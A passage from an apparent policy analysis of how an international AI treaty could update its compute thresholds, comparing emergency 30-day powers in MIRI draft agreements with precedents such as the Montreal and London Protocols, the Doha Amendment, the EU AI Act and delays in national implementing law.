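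Small differences in wording also matter. The International Tropical Timber Agreement gives producing countries 1,000 votes and consuming countries another 1,000, divided within each group partly by market share. To approve an amendment, its council needs two thirds of the producer votes cast and 60% of the consumer votes cast, and these must come from at least half of the members of each group. If the United States and China formed one such group, with votes in proportion to computing power, the United States would hold 88% of the group's votes and make up "at least half" of its members. It could then meet the group's requirements without China, whereas a rule requiring "more than half" of the members would give China a veto.

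### Whether weighting is fair

Critics object that weighted votes entrench the leading states. The states that create most of the danger would decide how far to limit it, and a country with no AI companies could suffer from an accident without having had a say in the rule that might have prevented it. A leading state's weight could also grow as its companies succeed, since the five American companies added eight percentage points to their share in less than two years. A government trying to catch up would be bound by rules that its strongest competitor could keep from changing.

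Total computing power is also a crude measure of responsibility. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories use less than half of it, and much of the rest runs ordinary products such as advertising systems. If votes were weighted by total computing power, a state could gain votes on frontier safety because of chips used to recommend videos.

Supporters of weighted votes reply that equal votes are not obviously fairer. Under a headcount rule, states that bear almost none of the burden could impose it on others and trade their votes for favours elsewhere. If the rule drove out the states that host AI training, it would also fail the countries it was meant to protect. Weights also adjust as new developers emerge, unlike a fixed list of named states.

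The history of the ozone treaty partly supports both sides. Its parties dropped the consumption test within three years, and China and India joined only after that. But the meeting that dropped the test also created the fund for developing countries, so the voting rule may have mattered less than the money. The parties replaced the test with another protection for the industrialised countries, which by then would have been outnumbered in a simple headcount.

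The reply is weaker for AI than for ships or chemicals. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute, so an old compute threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Anyone who can block an update can therefore in effect loosen the rule.

The original Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by scheduling a cut to 50% of 1986 consumption that would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, with at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Large consumers could then block the cut only with broad support. If an AI treaty treated an agreed cut in its threshold this way, the United States would have enough computing power to meet the weight requirement alone, but it would still need 99 other states to vote with it. The difficulty would be persuading the United States to accept the clause.

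## Emergency changes that take effect before approval

An emergency change lapses unless the parties approve it, whereas in an opt-out procedure their silence counts as acceptance.

Usually, a technical body or its head changes a rule, and the new rule applies immediately for a fixed period, often a few weeks. Before the period ends, states confirm the change or let it lapse. In some designs, a single state can end the change with a veto. This speed is attractive for AI because even an uncontested change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annexes takes about a year, and a compute threshold can lose much of its original coverage in that time.

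### A 30-day power in a draft AI agreement

The most detailed proposal for AI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also includes an emergency power, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes as well.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training runs and test models under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, or the size at which a chip cluster must be in a monitored facility. The change would expire after 30 days unless both governments approved its continuation.

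Such speed is useful because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2 by itself. After another improvement of that size, states would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to keep its original coverage. The technical body would have some chance of noticing the improvement, because developers would have to report training runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance and the body could test the resulting models.

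The 30-day period suits some changes better than others. A lower compute threshold can apply on the day the Director-General announces it, but a lower cluster limit takes much longer to carry out. The draft gives parties 120 days to gather their clusters into monitored facilities at the start, and normally requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. If the Director-General halved the limit from 16 H100s to 8, the change would probably lapse before most owners had complied. If an emergency limit on research lapses, researchers can publish the restricted method, and no later vote can undo that. Announcing the limit might also show rivals which line of research is promising.

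The power covers training, but an emergency could involve a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model much better at some critical task. Lowering the training threshold would not prevent this.

Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, but the draft does not make clear whether this veto covers emergency changes. The general veto clause has no waiting period, so if it does cover them, either government could end an emergency change on the first day. The 30 days would then be a maximum rather than a guaranteed minimum.

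The draft also doesn't limit emergency changes to tightening the rules. Suppose a Director-General argued that a safety project urgently needed more compute and raised the ban's threshold to 10^25 FLOP for 30 days. About 3,900 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could finish a run of that size before the change lapsed, and the model would still exist afterwards.

Some of the technical body's other powers have no expiry date. It could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe. It could also require chips to be switched off if inspectors couldn't verify their use. For a single worrying run, a pause is narrower than a new threshold and just as fast. But a Director-General who expected the Council to reject a threshold might pause a class of runs instead, and that pause would continue until a Council member vetoed it.

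Ordinary technical updates are subject to the same vetoes. Fundamental changes require an amendment, which takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. Other parties may recommend amendments but cannot vote on them or opt out. A government that disliked an amendment could only leave, which would require giving 12 months' notice and either giving up its large chip clusters or making them permanently unusable.

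### Update rules in other draft AI treaties

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a different version of the treaty. Its Article III includes the same 30-day power but has a council of 15 members, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by the parties. When an emergency change comes up for approval, the council has 24 hours to reach consensus, after which a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep a change in force, even if both the United States and China opposed it.

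The website's rule that one rejection within 90 days blocks a change applies only to amendments to the articles. A third of the parties must first support considering such an amendment. The revision procedure in *If Anyone Builds It* lets the technical staff change definitions and methods with a majority vote of the council. A threshold could therefore change overnight and remain in force by majority vote, while one small state could block a change to the voting rules.

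Under *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, silence also counts as approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A developer may start if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a run of that size needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has no emergency power to change the rules. It proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP that the parties would review at least once a year. They would also negotiate to create an agency that could adjust the thresholds. The draft doesn't specify how the parties or the agency would decide on changes, or whether a state could reject them.

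Miotti's emergency provisions are about enforcement. Each state must prepare and regularly test plans to stop a training run before or just after it crosses the compute limit, and to cut off access to a dangerous model. The draft also bans "highly dangerous" AI systems regardless of how much compute they used. A state could therefore act against a run below the limit without any change to the limit, but no international body has the authority to decide which systems are highly dangerous.

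The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to count compute. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, states would have to make sure its development paused. The proposal includes no vote by governments and no rule for settling disagreements between institutes. China had no official institute when the proposal appeared in 2025. Researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work, but it is unclear which of them would act for China.

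| Draft | Ordinary change to a threshold | Emergency change | Who can end an emergency change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, subject to veto | Immediate, for 30 days | The United States or China |
| If Anyone Builds It | Technical staff, with a council majority | Immediate, for 30 days | The council, by not approving it |
| Miotti | Yearly review, later an agency | None | Not applicable |
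| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | None, but states must pause models with unacceptable risk | Not applicable |

### Precedents in drug control and aviation

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, in force since December 1964, lets the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs control a drug before the WHO has finished assessing it. Any party or the WHO can report a substance that may need control. The WHO then assesses whether people are likely to abuse it and how much harm it does. In the meantime, the Commission, which has 53 member states, may require all parties to provisionally apply the controls for drugs in Schedule I, which includes heroin and morphine.

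The decision binds each party on the day it receives the notice. A party has 90 days to ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review the decision, which stays in force during the review. No state can opt out of the provisional controls, and an objection doesn't suspend them.

Under the convention, provisional control has no fixed end date and lasts until the Commission decides on the WHO's finding. The WHO's expert committee meets about once a year, so the wait could be long. Control therefore does not lapse if states are slow to decide, as it would under a 30-day limit, but delay prolongs the restriction. The Commission must also decide to impose provisional control, which makes it slower than an order from a single official.

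The aviation rules adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a weaker precedent, because governments approved them before they took effect. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, adopted changes to its security annex on 7 December 2001, 87 days after the attacks. The changes, which included extending parts of the annex to domestic flights, became effective on 15 April 2002, and states were expected to apply them from 1 July.

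The Council used the ordinary procedure of the Chicago Convention. Two thirds of its members must adopt a change, which becomes effective after at least three months unless a majority of all member states disapprove. A state that can't comply must notify the organisation that its rules differ. The change therefore became effective about seven months after the attacks, even with strong political support. Meanwhile, national governments acted alone. The United States closed its airspace on the day of the attacks and passed a new aviation security law in November.

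### How the EU can change its compute threshold

The EU AI Act's procedure for updating its computing threshold is faster than most treaty amendment procedures, but it isn't an emergency procedure. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties. The European Commission must change this figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms. It does this through a delegated act, a rule it can make without a new law.

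Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects, or earlier if both confirm that they won't object.

An objection from either institution stops the change for the whole EU. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object (361 of 720). The Council needs at least 72% of member states (20 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Silence counts as acceptance here too, but only the two institutions can object. A single government can't block the change or exempt itself from it.

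Three to six months is much shorter than the 18 months of the SOLAS procedure, but if AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would still grow 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold in that time. The Commission appears not to have used the power so far. Changing the threshold is less urgent because the Commission can also designate an individual model below it as posing systemic risk.

Other EU laws have an emergency procedure. Under the 2012 regulation on biocidal products, such as disinfectants and insecticides, the Commission can in some urgent cases adopt a delegated act that applies at once and stays in force unless Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act has no such procedure for changing its threshold.

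Neither of the American examples that Scholefield and colleagues mention was in force long enough to show how well it worked. President Biden's executive order, which let the Secretary of Commerce update its reporting threshold, lasted only 15 months. A California bill, SB 1047, would have given a state agency a similar power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

### When states veto or ignore the change

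A 30-day change that depends on two approvals may often fail. If the American and Chinese governments were each 70% likely to approve a change and decided independently, it would survive 49% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a change that needed a majority of a 15-member council would survive about 95% of the time. Real governments would look at the same evidence and talk to one another, so the difference would be smaller. A leading state that lost the council vote could also ignore the result or leave.

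If the change lapses, the month-long pause achieves little by itself. A developer that saved its progress could resume on day 31, and time horizons would have grown only about 1.2-fold during the pause. The pause helps more if testers use it to find out whether the danger is real, or if governments use it to agree on a narrower rule.

A treaty could reverse the default so that the change continues unless every council member votes to end it. The World Trade Organization has used a similar rule since 1995 for rulings in trade disputes, which members adopt unless they reject them by consensus. With the United States and China as the council's only members, either government could keep a restriction in place indefinitely. As a compromise, the treaty could extend the change by 60 days if one of them supports it and require the support of both for anything longer.

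Emergency changes also work poorly with long objection windows. If an emergency change expired after 30 days but 150 parties had 12 months to object to the permanent version, the old threshold would return for 11 months. To avoid this gap, the emergency period would have to last as long as the ordinary procedure, or a small council would have to confirm the change, as in both versions of the MIRI treaty.

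### Mistaken alarms and their costs

Most alarms could be false even if the tests were fairly good. Suppose 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of safe models. On average, it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so only about 16% of alarms would be real. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, about 62% of the models flagged by both would be dangerous. That share could be lower if the tests had a flaw in common, which they might.

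People can also dispute what a test result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but a model that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti proposes tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help, but such a trial would probably take longer than 30 days.

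Acting on weak evidence can be reasonable if a pause costs little. At a probability of 16%, a pause is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about six times its cost. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues' figures. Spread over four years, that is roughly $650 a month, so 10,000 idle chips would cost a developer about $6.5 million a month before staff and other expenses. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips to run existing models.

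Missing a release date could cost a developer much more. The new threshold would apply to all developers, but a developer that had finished a similar training run a week earlier would keep its model and gain an advantage. States could compensate developers for false alarms, perhaps from a fund to which leading AI states contributed the most. This would make developers more willing to cooperate. However, a Director-General who had to justify each payment might hesitate to act when the evidence was uncertain but the danger was large.

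### Abuse and repeated renewal

A government could also press the Director-General to use an emergency change against a rival. Suppose a Chinese developer declares a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the Director-General lowers the ban threshold to 7 × 10^23. The new limit applies to everyone, but it stops that run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body shares information about declared runs with both governments, so each would know which limit would stop the other's runs. The agency proposed on the book's website would share such information only if it found a violation.

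Scher and colleagues worry about a different kind of misuse, in which "overzealous actors" impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. The Council's review is their main protection against this. Council members can also recall the Director-General, but their draft seems to require consensus, which would let one government protect an official who favoured it. The version on the website requires only two thirds of the Council.

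The Director-General could get around the 30-day limit by renewing a change repeatedly. Neither Article III nor Article XIV of Scher and colleagues' draft prevents them from issuing the same change again on day 31. Banning identical changes wouldn't help much, because the Director-General could reissue the change with a slightly different number.

Temporary measures can last for years, as one example from American drug law shows. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration placed a broad class of fentanyl-related substances under its strictest controls for two years. Congress extended the measure repeatedly before making it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it began. Elected lawmakers approved each extension. A treaty that let one official renew an emergency change alone would lack that safeguard.

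| Weakness | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Council members disagree after 30 days | A 60-day extension if one leading state supports the change | One state can prolong a pause that the other opposes |
| Mistaken alarm | A second test by a separate team within 10 days | Both teams may use the same flawed method |
| Pressure to target a rival | Written reasons and evidence for the Council, and a limit on the size of each cut | A small cut can still stop a particular run |
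| Using the power to loosen rules | Emergency changes can only tighten them | A mistaken cut stays until it lapses or the Council ends it |
| Costs to developers | Compensation after a mistaken alarm, and exceptions for low-risk projects | Lost market position is hard to measure |
| Repeated renewal | No more than 90 days a year on the same subject without approval, unless there is new evidence | Someone has to judge whether the evidence is new |

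The safeguards can conflict with one another and with the need for speed. Publishing the evidence would make abuse harder but might reveal how to make a model dangerous, so the Director-General may have to show it only to council members and a few independent scientists. Waiting for a second test would prevent some mistaken pauses but could let a dangerous run finish. The Director-General could instead act first, and the change would lapse after 10 days if the second team didn't confirm the result.

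## Applying amendments provisionally

Governments can agree among themselves to apply an adopted amendment provisionally, before it enters into force. This avoids a long wait without relying on a technical body's emergency powers.

### Article 25 and the 2021 guide

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty, or part of one, applies provisionally if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states have agreed on it "in some other manner". A state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to become a party. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, explains these rules in more detail in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). The guide isn't binding, but most of it describes existing law.

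A treaty can require provisional application from the start and let states opt in or out by declaration. If the treaty doesn't mention the subject, states can conclude a separate treaty or pass a resolution at a meeting, as long as the resolution reflects the agreement of the states concerned. A single state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, but the other states must expressly accept the declaration, and a lack of objections isn't enough. The Commission dropped the reference to "negotiating" states, so states that joined a treaty later can take part.

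Provisional application creates a binding obligation unless the states agree otherwise, and a state that breaks it is responsible under international law. But this obligation is much easier to end than obligations under a treaty in force. The Vienna Convention normally requires at least 12 months' notice to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Commission decided against applying that rule to provisional application, so a state can sometimes stop on the day its notice arrives. It can also stop while still planning to ratify. Rights and duties that arose during provisional application survive its end, unless the states agreed otherwise.

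Domestic law limits provisional application only if the states write the limit into their agreement. Once a state has agreed without conditions, it can't cite its own laws to justify not complying. It can claim that its consent was invalid only if giving it obviously violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may give consent. Many trade agreements therefore provide for a party to apply them provisionally only "if its constitutional requirements permit", or use similar wording.

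Such conditions can cause long disputes. Under Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement on energy investment and trade, signatories apply the treaty provisionally to the extent consistent with their constitution, laws and regulations. Russia signed, never ratified, and gave notice in 2009 that it would not join. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos still won about $50 billion from Russia in arbitration in 2014. A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016 because it found the arbitration clause inconsistent with Russian law, and an appeal court reinstated them in 2020. An AI treaty with a similar condition could leave inspectors unsure for years which duties a state had accepted.

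### The carbon dioxide export amendment

The London Protocol of 1996 bans dumping waste at sea, with a short list of exceptions. Its parties added carbon dioxide stored under the seabed to the list in 2006, but Article 6 still banned the export of waste for dumping. A country without suitable rock under its own waters therefore couldn't send its carbon dioxide to a country that had such rock. On 30 October 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to allow such exports.

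The amendment enters into force after two thirds of the parties accept it, and it binds only the parties that accept it. In 2009 two thirds meant 24 of 37 parties. By October 2019 only six had accepted it: Norway, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Iran, Finland and Estonia. The protocol had also gained members by then, and each new member that didn't accept the amendment made the two-thirds threshold harder to reach.

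The IEA, an intergovernmental energy organisation, had already listed provisional application as one way around the problem. Norway proposed it in 2019, with support from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and the parties agreed to it by resolution on 11 October. The amendment had no clause on provisional application, so the resolution was an agreement "in some other manner". IMO's *Addressing barriers to transboundary carbon capture and storage* describes the result as allowing exports "under certain circumstances".

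*From barrier to enabler*, an article by Zero Emissions Platform, a group that advises the EU on carbon storage, explains how a government can provisionally apply the amendment to Article 6 of the London Protocol. The government deposits a declaration with the IMO, agrees with the receiving state on who issues permits and enforces the rules, and notifies the IMO of that agreement. It doesn't have to accept the amendment first. Denmark started applying the amendment 26 days before accepting it, and Switzerland two days before. Provisional application binds only the parties that deposit a declaration, according to an editor's note in the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the London Protocol* (2009).

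By August 2026, 16 parties had accepted the amendment, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*. Thirteen of them also apply it provisionally, the first being Norway in June 2020 and the latest Japan in January 2026. The other three, Croatia, Estonia and Iran, do not. Germany may be the next to accept. Clean Energy Wire's *German lawmakers pave way for CO2 export and offshore storage* reports that its parliament has voted to ratify the amendment, but Germany was not yet on the August list.

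*London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) says that 37 of 55 parties must accept the amendment for it to enter into force. The Zero Emissions Platform counts 56 parties, which would strictly require 38 acceptances. On Dixon's figure, 21 more parties must accept. At the average pace since the 2019 resolution, about three acceptances every two years, the amendment would enter into force around 2040. At the 2025 pace of four a year, it would enter into force around 2031.

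Provisional application has already made a practical difference. Governments have notified the IMO of at least 11 agreements between pairs of countries, and Norway is a party to seven of them. Dixon, who attends the meetings for a research programme on carbon storage, credits the 2019 resolution with enabling Northern Lights, a Norwegian project that started operating in 2025. Governments don't appear to have become less eager to accept the amendment now that they can use it provisionally. Six parties accepted it in the ten years before the resolution and ten in the seven years after, though interest in carbon storage also grew.

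The London Protocol is a less encouraging example for limits on AI because the amendment lifts a ban, so a government that applies it early gains a business opportunity and gives up nothing. Another amendment to the same protocol, adopted in 2013, would restrict marine geoengineering, which includes attempts to make the sea absorb more carbon dioxide. By November 2025 only nine parties had accepted it, and the parties have not agreed to apply it provisionally. The 2013 amendment covers only ocean fertilisation, while companies are pursuing other techniques. According to Dixon, the parties are debating whether they can amend it before it enters into force. A compute threshold could likewise become obsolete before it binds anyone.

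### The Doha Amendment's single day in force

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. On 8 December 2012, the parties adopted an amendment in Doha with new targets for 2013 to 2020. The new period began 24 days later, so ordinary ratification could not have brought the amendment into force in time.

The parties anticipated this and decided that any party could apply the amendment provisionally, as a binding obligation, by notifying the UN. Parties that chose not to do so would carry out their commitments from 1 January 2013 "in a manner consistent with their national legislation or domestic processes", which was a political promise.

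The amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the 192 parties, or 144. Only 38 parties, including the European Union, had targets under it, so at least 106 acceptances had to come from governments with no new target and little reason to hurry. The 144th acceptance came on 2 October 2020. The amendment entered into force 90 days later, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

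The EU and its members had meanwhile cut emissions under their own 2009 climate laws. Provisional application added little, because willing governments could act without it and some large emitters had no targets to apply. Russia and Japan declined to take on new targets, Canada was leaving the protocol, and the United States had never joined. For AI, this suggests counting only acceptances by states that host significant AI development toward an amendment's entry into force. A treaty could also start the term of a fixed-term threshold when the threshold enters into force.

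### Syria and Iran

Syria's provisional application of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the fastest case. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to strike. On 14 September, Syria deposited its instrument of accession to the convention, which would enter into force for it 30 days later, and declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until then. Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October and oversaw the first destruction of equipment on 6 October, eight days before Syria formally became a party.

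The legal basis was unusual because the convention has no clause on provisional application and the negotiators never discussed it. The OPCW's Director-General replied that he would forward Syria's "request" to the parties, and neither they nor the organisation objected. The International Law Commission cites the case as an example of a unilateral declaration, although under its own standard the other parties should have accepted the declaration expressly. On 27 September the UN Security Council also ordered Syria to cooperate, so the inspectors didn't depend on the declaration alone.

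The speed had much to do with the threat of force, and Syria still did not comply fully. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, and Syria's declaration of its weapons remained incomplete for years. The lesson for an AI treaty is that inspectors could start work within weeks because an organisation with staff and procedures already existed.

Iran shows how easily a state can stop applying an agreement provisionally. It signed the Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, on 18 December 2003 and promised to follow it pending ratification. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped within days. Under the 2015 nuclear deal it applied the protocol provisionally from 16 January 2016 and was to seek ratification by October 2023. It stopped again on 23 February 2021, after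 the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions.

The two periods lasted about 26 and 61 months, together less than a third of the time since Iran signed. Before each one ended, the Iranian parliament had passed a law requiring the government to stop, in the first case if Iran was referred to the Security Council and in the second if sanctions continued. Other governments could see the date coming but had no legal way to prevent Iran from stopping. Being able to stop also gave Iran something to bargain with, which it would probably have lost by ratifying.

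| Case | Wait that provisional application avoided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide exports | Since 2020, possibly until the 2030s | 13 states apply the amendment |
| Doha Amendment | Up to eight years | Governments relied mainly on national laws |
| Syria | 30 days | Full membership on 14 October 2013 |
| Iran | Ratification never came | Stopped in 2006 and 2021 |

### A provisional clause for compute thresholds

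An AI treaty could make provisional application the default, so that a lower threshold would apply soon after adoption unless a state declared otherwise. Such a clause might have five parts.

1. Each party applies a lower compute threshold provisionally from the thirtieth day after adoption, unless it declares before then that it will not.
2. A declaration covers one amendment only. A party can't refuse all future ones in advance.
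3. A party can stop on 90 days' notice. An objection to the amendment counts as notice.
4. If one leading AI state declares itself out or gives notice, the others may stop on the same date.
5. Provisional application ends when the amendment enters into force for the party, when it fails, or after 24 months.

A 1994 agreement counted silence as consent to provisional application. The UN General Assembly adopted it that July to rewrite the Law of the Sea Convention's rules on deep-seabed mining. States that had consented to its adoption would apply it provisionally from 16 November unless they told the UN before then that they would not, which gave them 111 days to opt out. The United States applied it and took part in the new seabed authority as a provisional member until 1998, although the Senate has never approved the convention. A US administration may therefore be willing to apply an amendment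 provisionally even if the Senate would not approve it.

For a state that doesn't opt out, the wait after adoption would fall from the SOLAS minimum of 18 months to one month. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, matching a model that just meets a new threshold would take about 9% less compute after one month and about 80% less after 18 months.

### What a leading state would probably do

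Suppose the parties halve the threshold. The United States could stay silent, opt out within 30 days, or stay silent and leave later.

The Iranian case gives reason to fear that a state will leave later, but the fourth part of the clause makes this less attractive. In the earlier payoff example, a state does best to accept the amendment, whatever its rival does, if the advantage d from being exempt alone is below 1. Assume that a full year alone is worth d = 4 and that the advantage builds up evenly. Then d stays below 1 if the rival can follow in less than three months. With 90 days' notice, the rival could be free on the same day. The state that planned to leave would still have a head start, perhaps of some weeks, in preparing its training run. If the Commission's default applied and a state could stop applying the amendment at once, its rival might learn about it only after the run had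 begun.

An opt-out within 30 days is much more likely, given that the United States has objected to being bound by silence on health rules and China made a declaration under the Stockholm Convention. Both might refuse to join without a standing declaration, which would remove the second part of the clause and make amendments opt-in for the two states that matter most.

Even then the clause would do little harm. If both states opted out, their position would be the same as under the ordinary procedure, with the objection window still open. The other parties would also learn of the opt-outs within a month rather than on the last day of a long window. But a month is too short for many governments to consult their parliaments, so some would opt out as a precaution. Beijing could then mistake a cautious refusal by Washington for a hostile one.

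Domestic law makes it more realistic to apply part of an amendment provisionally than all of it. A US president can agree to apply a rule provisionally only if existing law lets the executive carry it out. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs, so a lower reporting threshold might be possible without Congress, at least under a willing administration. A ban on private training runs above a lower limit would probably need new legislation. Article 25 lets states apply part of a treaty provisionally, so the clause could allow a party to accept the new reporting threshold while it seeks authority for the limit. Inspectors would then get most of the information before that party accepted the limit.

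Like an emergency power, the clause should cover only changes that tighten the rules. States are quick to apply a change provisionally when it allows something they want, as with carbon dioxide exports. If the parties voted to raise the threshold, every leading state would probably start applying the higher threshold on day 30.

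## The delay between international rules and national law

An amendment can be in force between states without binding any company. Suppose a treaty's compute threshold falls from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 July 2029, but one party's law still contains the old number. A developer there can lawfully start a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP the next day. Other states can complain because the government has broken the treaty and can't use its own law as an excuse, but no court in that country can stop the run.

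### Direct effect and implementing laws

In some countries, a treaty becomes part of national law once the state has ratified and published it. The Dutch constitution also gives some treaty provisions priority over statutes. In other countries, including the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, a treaty has no effect on companies until parliament, or a minister using powers from parliament, writes it into law. The US constitution makes treaties the law of the land, but courts directly apply only "self-executing" treaties, which need no further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice because the relevant treaties were not self-executing.

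Direct effect would probably do little to shorten the delay for AI rules. A treaty clause would typically read "each party shall require developers to report", which is a duty on governments, so even a Dutch court could not enforce it against a company. Treaties also rarely set fines or name the agency that collects them. Nearly every party would therefore need a national law, and the delay would depend on how that law incorporates later amendments.

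A national law can copy a figure from the treaty, but then someone has to edit the law each time the figure changes. It can instead refer to the treaty "as amended", so that a new figure applies in national law as soon as it applies between states. British lawyers call this an ambulatory reference.

### How long the Novichok changes took

The new entries for Novichok nerve agents bound every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention from 7 June 2020. Australia updated its regulations the same day, according to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, published by the country's safeguards office, ASNO. The office had consulted industry and found that nobody in Australia made or used the chemicals, or ever had, so the change cost businesses nothing.

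In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), the Commerce Department agency that collects companies' chemical declarations, changed its regulations on 7 January 2021, seven months late. Congress didn't have to vote, and the rule took effect the day the agency published it. Canada took almost eight months.

The European Union isn't a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it couldn't put the changes into effect with one law. Its member states are all parties, and each is responsible for its own rules on declarations and licences. In the United Kingdom, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets ministers amend the Act by order when the convention changes, but both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. This procedure takes more work than an agency rule but much less than a new act.

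The convention's general ban on chemical weapons limited the harm from these gaps. A compute threshold might not be backed by a similar ban, in which case a training run between the new threshold and the old one would be legal until national law was updated.

A closer parallel to a moving threshold is the concentration above which companies must declare mixtures containing certain Schedule 2 chemicals under the convention. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the American figure in July 2023, more than 13 years after the convention's parties agreed on guidelines for such limits in December 2009. This is an extreme case because the guidelines had no binding deadline, but it shows that changing a number can take a long time when nobody is pressing for it.

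### The British backlog in shipping rules

The United Kingdom fell far behind in putting international shipping amendments into national law, although it had accepted them and ministers could make most of the necessary regulations without a new act. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Shipping* (2018), a minister traced the backlog to a list of overdue measures that officials drew up in early 2016. In September 2021 a member of the House of Lords said over 40 changes were outstanding.

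The transport department said it had not prioritised this work because ships constantly cross borders and operators tend to follow the international rules anyway. The same peer disputed this in the *Merchant Shipping (Prevention of Air Pollution from Ships) (Amendment) Regulations 2021 Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2021). But the department's argument has some merit, because foreign ports inspect ships. AI developers can train a model without leaving the country, so an AI treaty would have no equivalent check unless other states restricted access to their markets.

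An audit in October 2021 identified 13 sets of international regulations that were overdue for adoption into British law. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *22nd Report of Session 2022–23* (2022) criticised "unacceptably long delays" and printed the Department for Transport's plan to finish by the end of 2023. In May 2023 four sets were still outstanding, including one on fire protection. In Parallel Parliament's *Merchant Shipping (Fire Protection) Regulations 2023 Debate* (2023), Baroness Scott moved a motion regretting a "20-year delay" to the fire protection rules. The regulations on cargoes date from 2024, so the department missed its target. In November 2024 Lord Hendy, a transport minister, confirmed in a letter that everything on the 2021 list was now in British law (*Lord Hendy to Baroness Randerson*, 2024).

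Parliament had already created a remedy in the *Deregulation Act 2015*, which added section 306A to the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*. The section lets ministers write regulations that refer to a treaty "as modified from time to time". The explanatory notes to the 2015 Act give slow implementation as a reason for the change and mention that inspectors in foreign ports had challenged British ships. But the power is optional, and ministers still had to replace each old set of regulations with one that used it, so the remedy took effect only as they cleared the backlog.

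Where ministers have used the power, the national delay has disappeared. Keir Mather's ministerial statement of 16 December 2025, *Changes to international maritime law*, listed more than a dozen amendments that would take effect in Britain through these references. Most did so on 1 January 2026, the same day they took effect internationally. They ranged from an updated name for a professional body that certifies coating inspectors to significant new requirements for detecting and fighting fires on ferries that carry vehicles.

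### NRDC v. EPA

American courts have considered what happens when national law refers to a treaty whose parties keep making decisions. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted it to end developed countries' production and consumption of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 they agreed that the United States could use 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, with at most 7,659 tonnes coming from new production and the rest from existing stocks. They also decided that countries should take their stocks into account when authorising new production.

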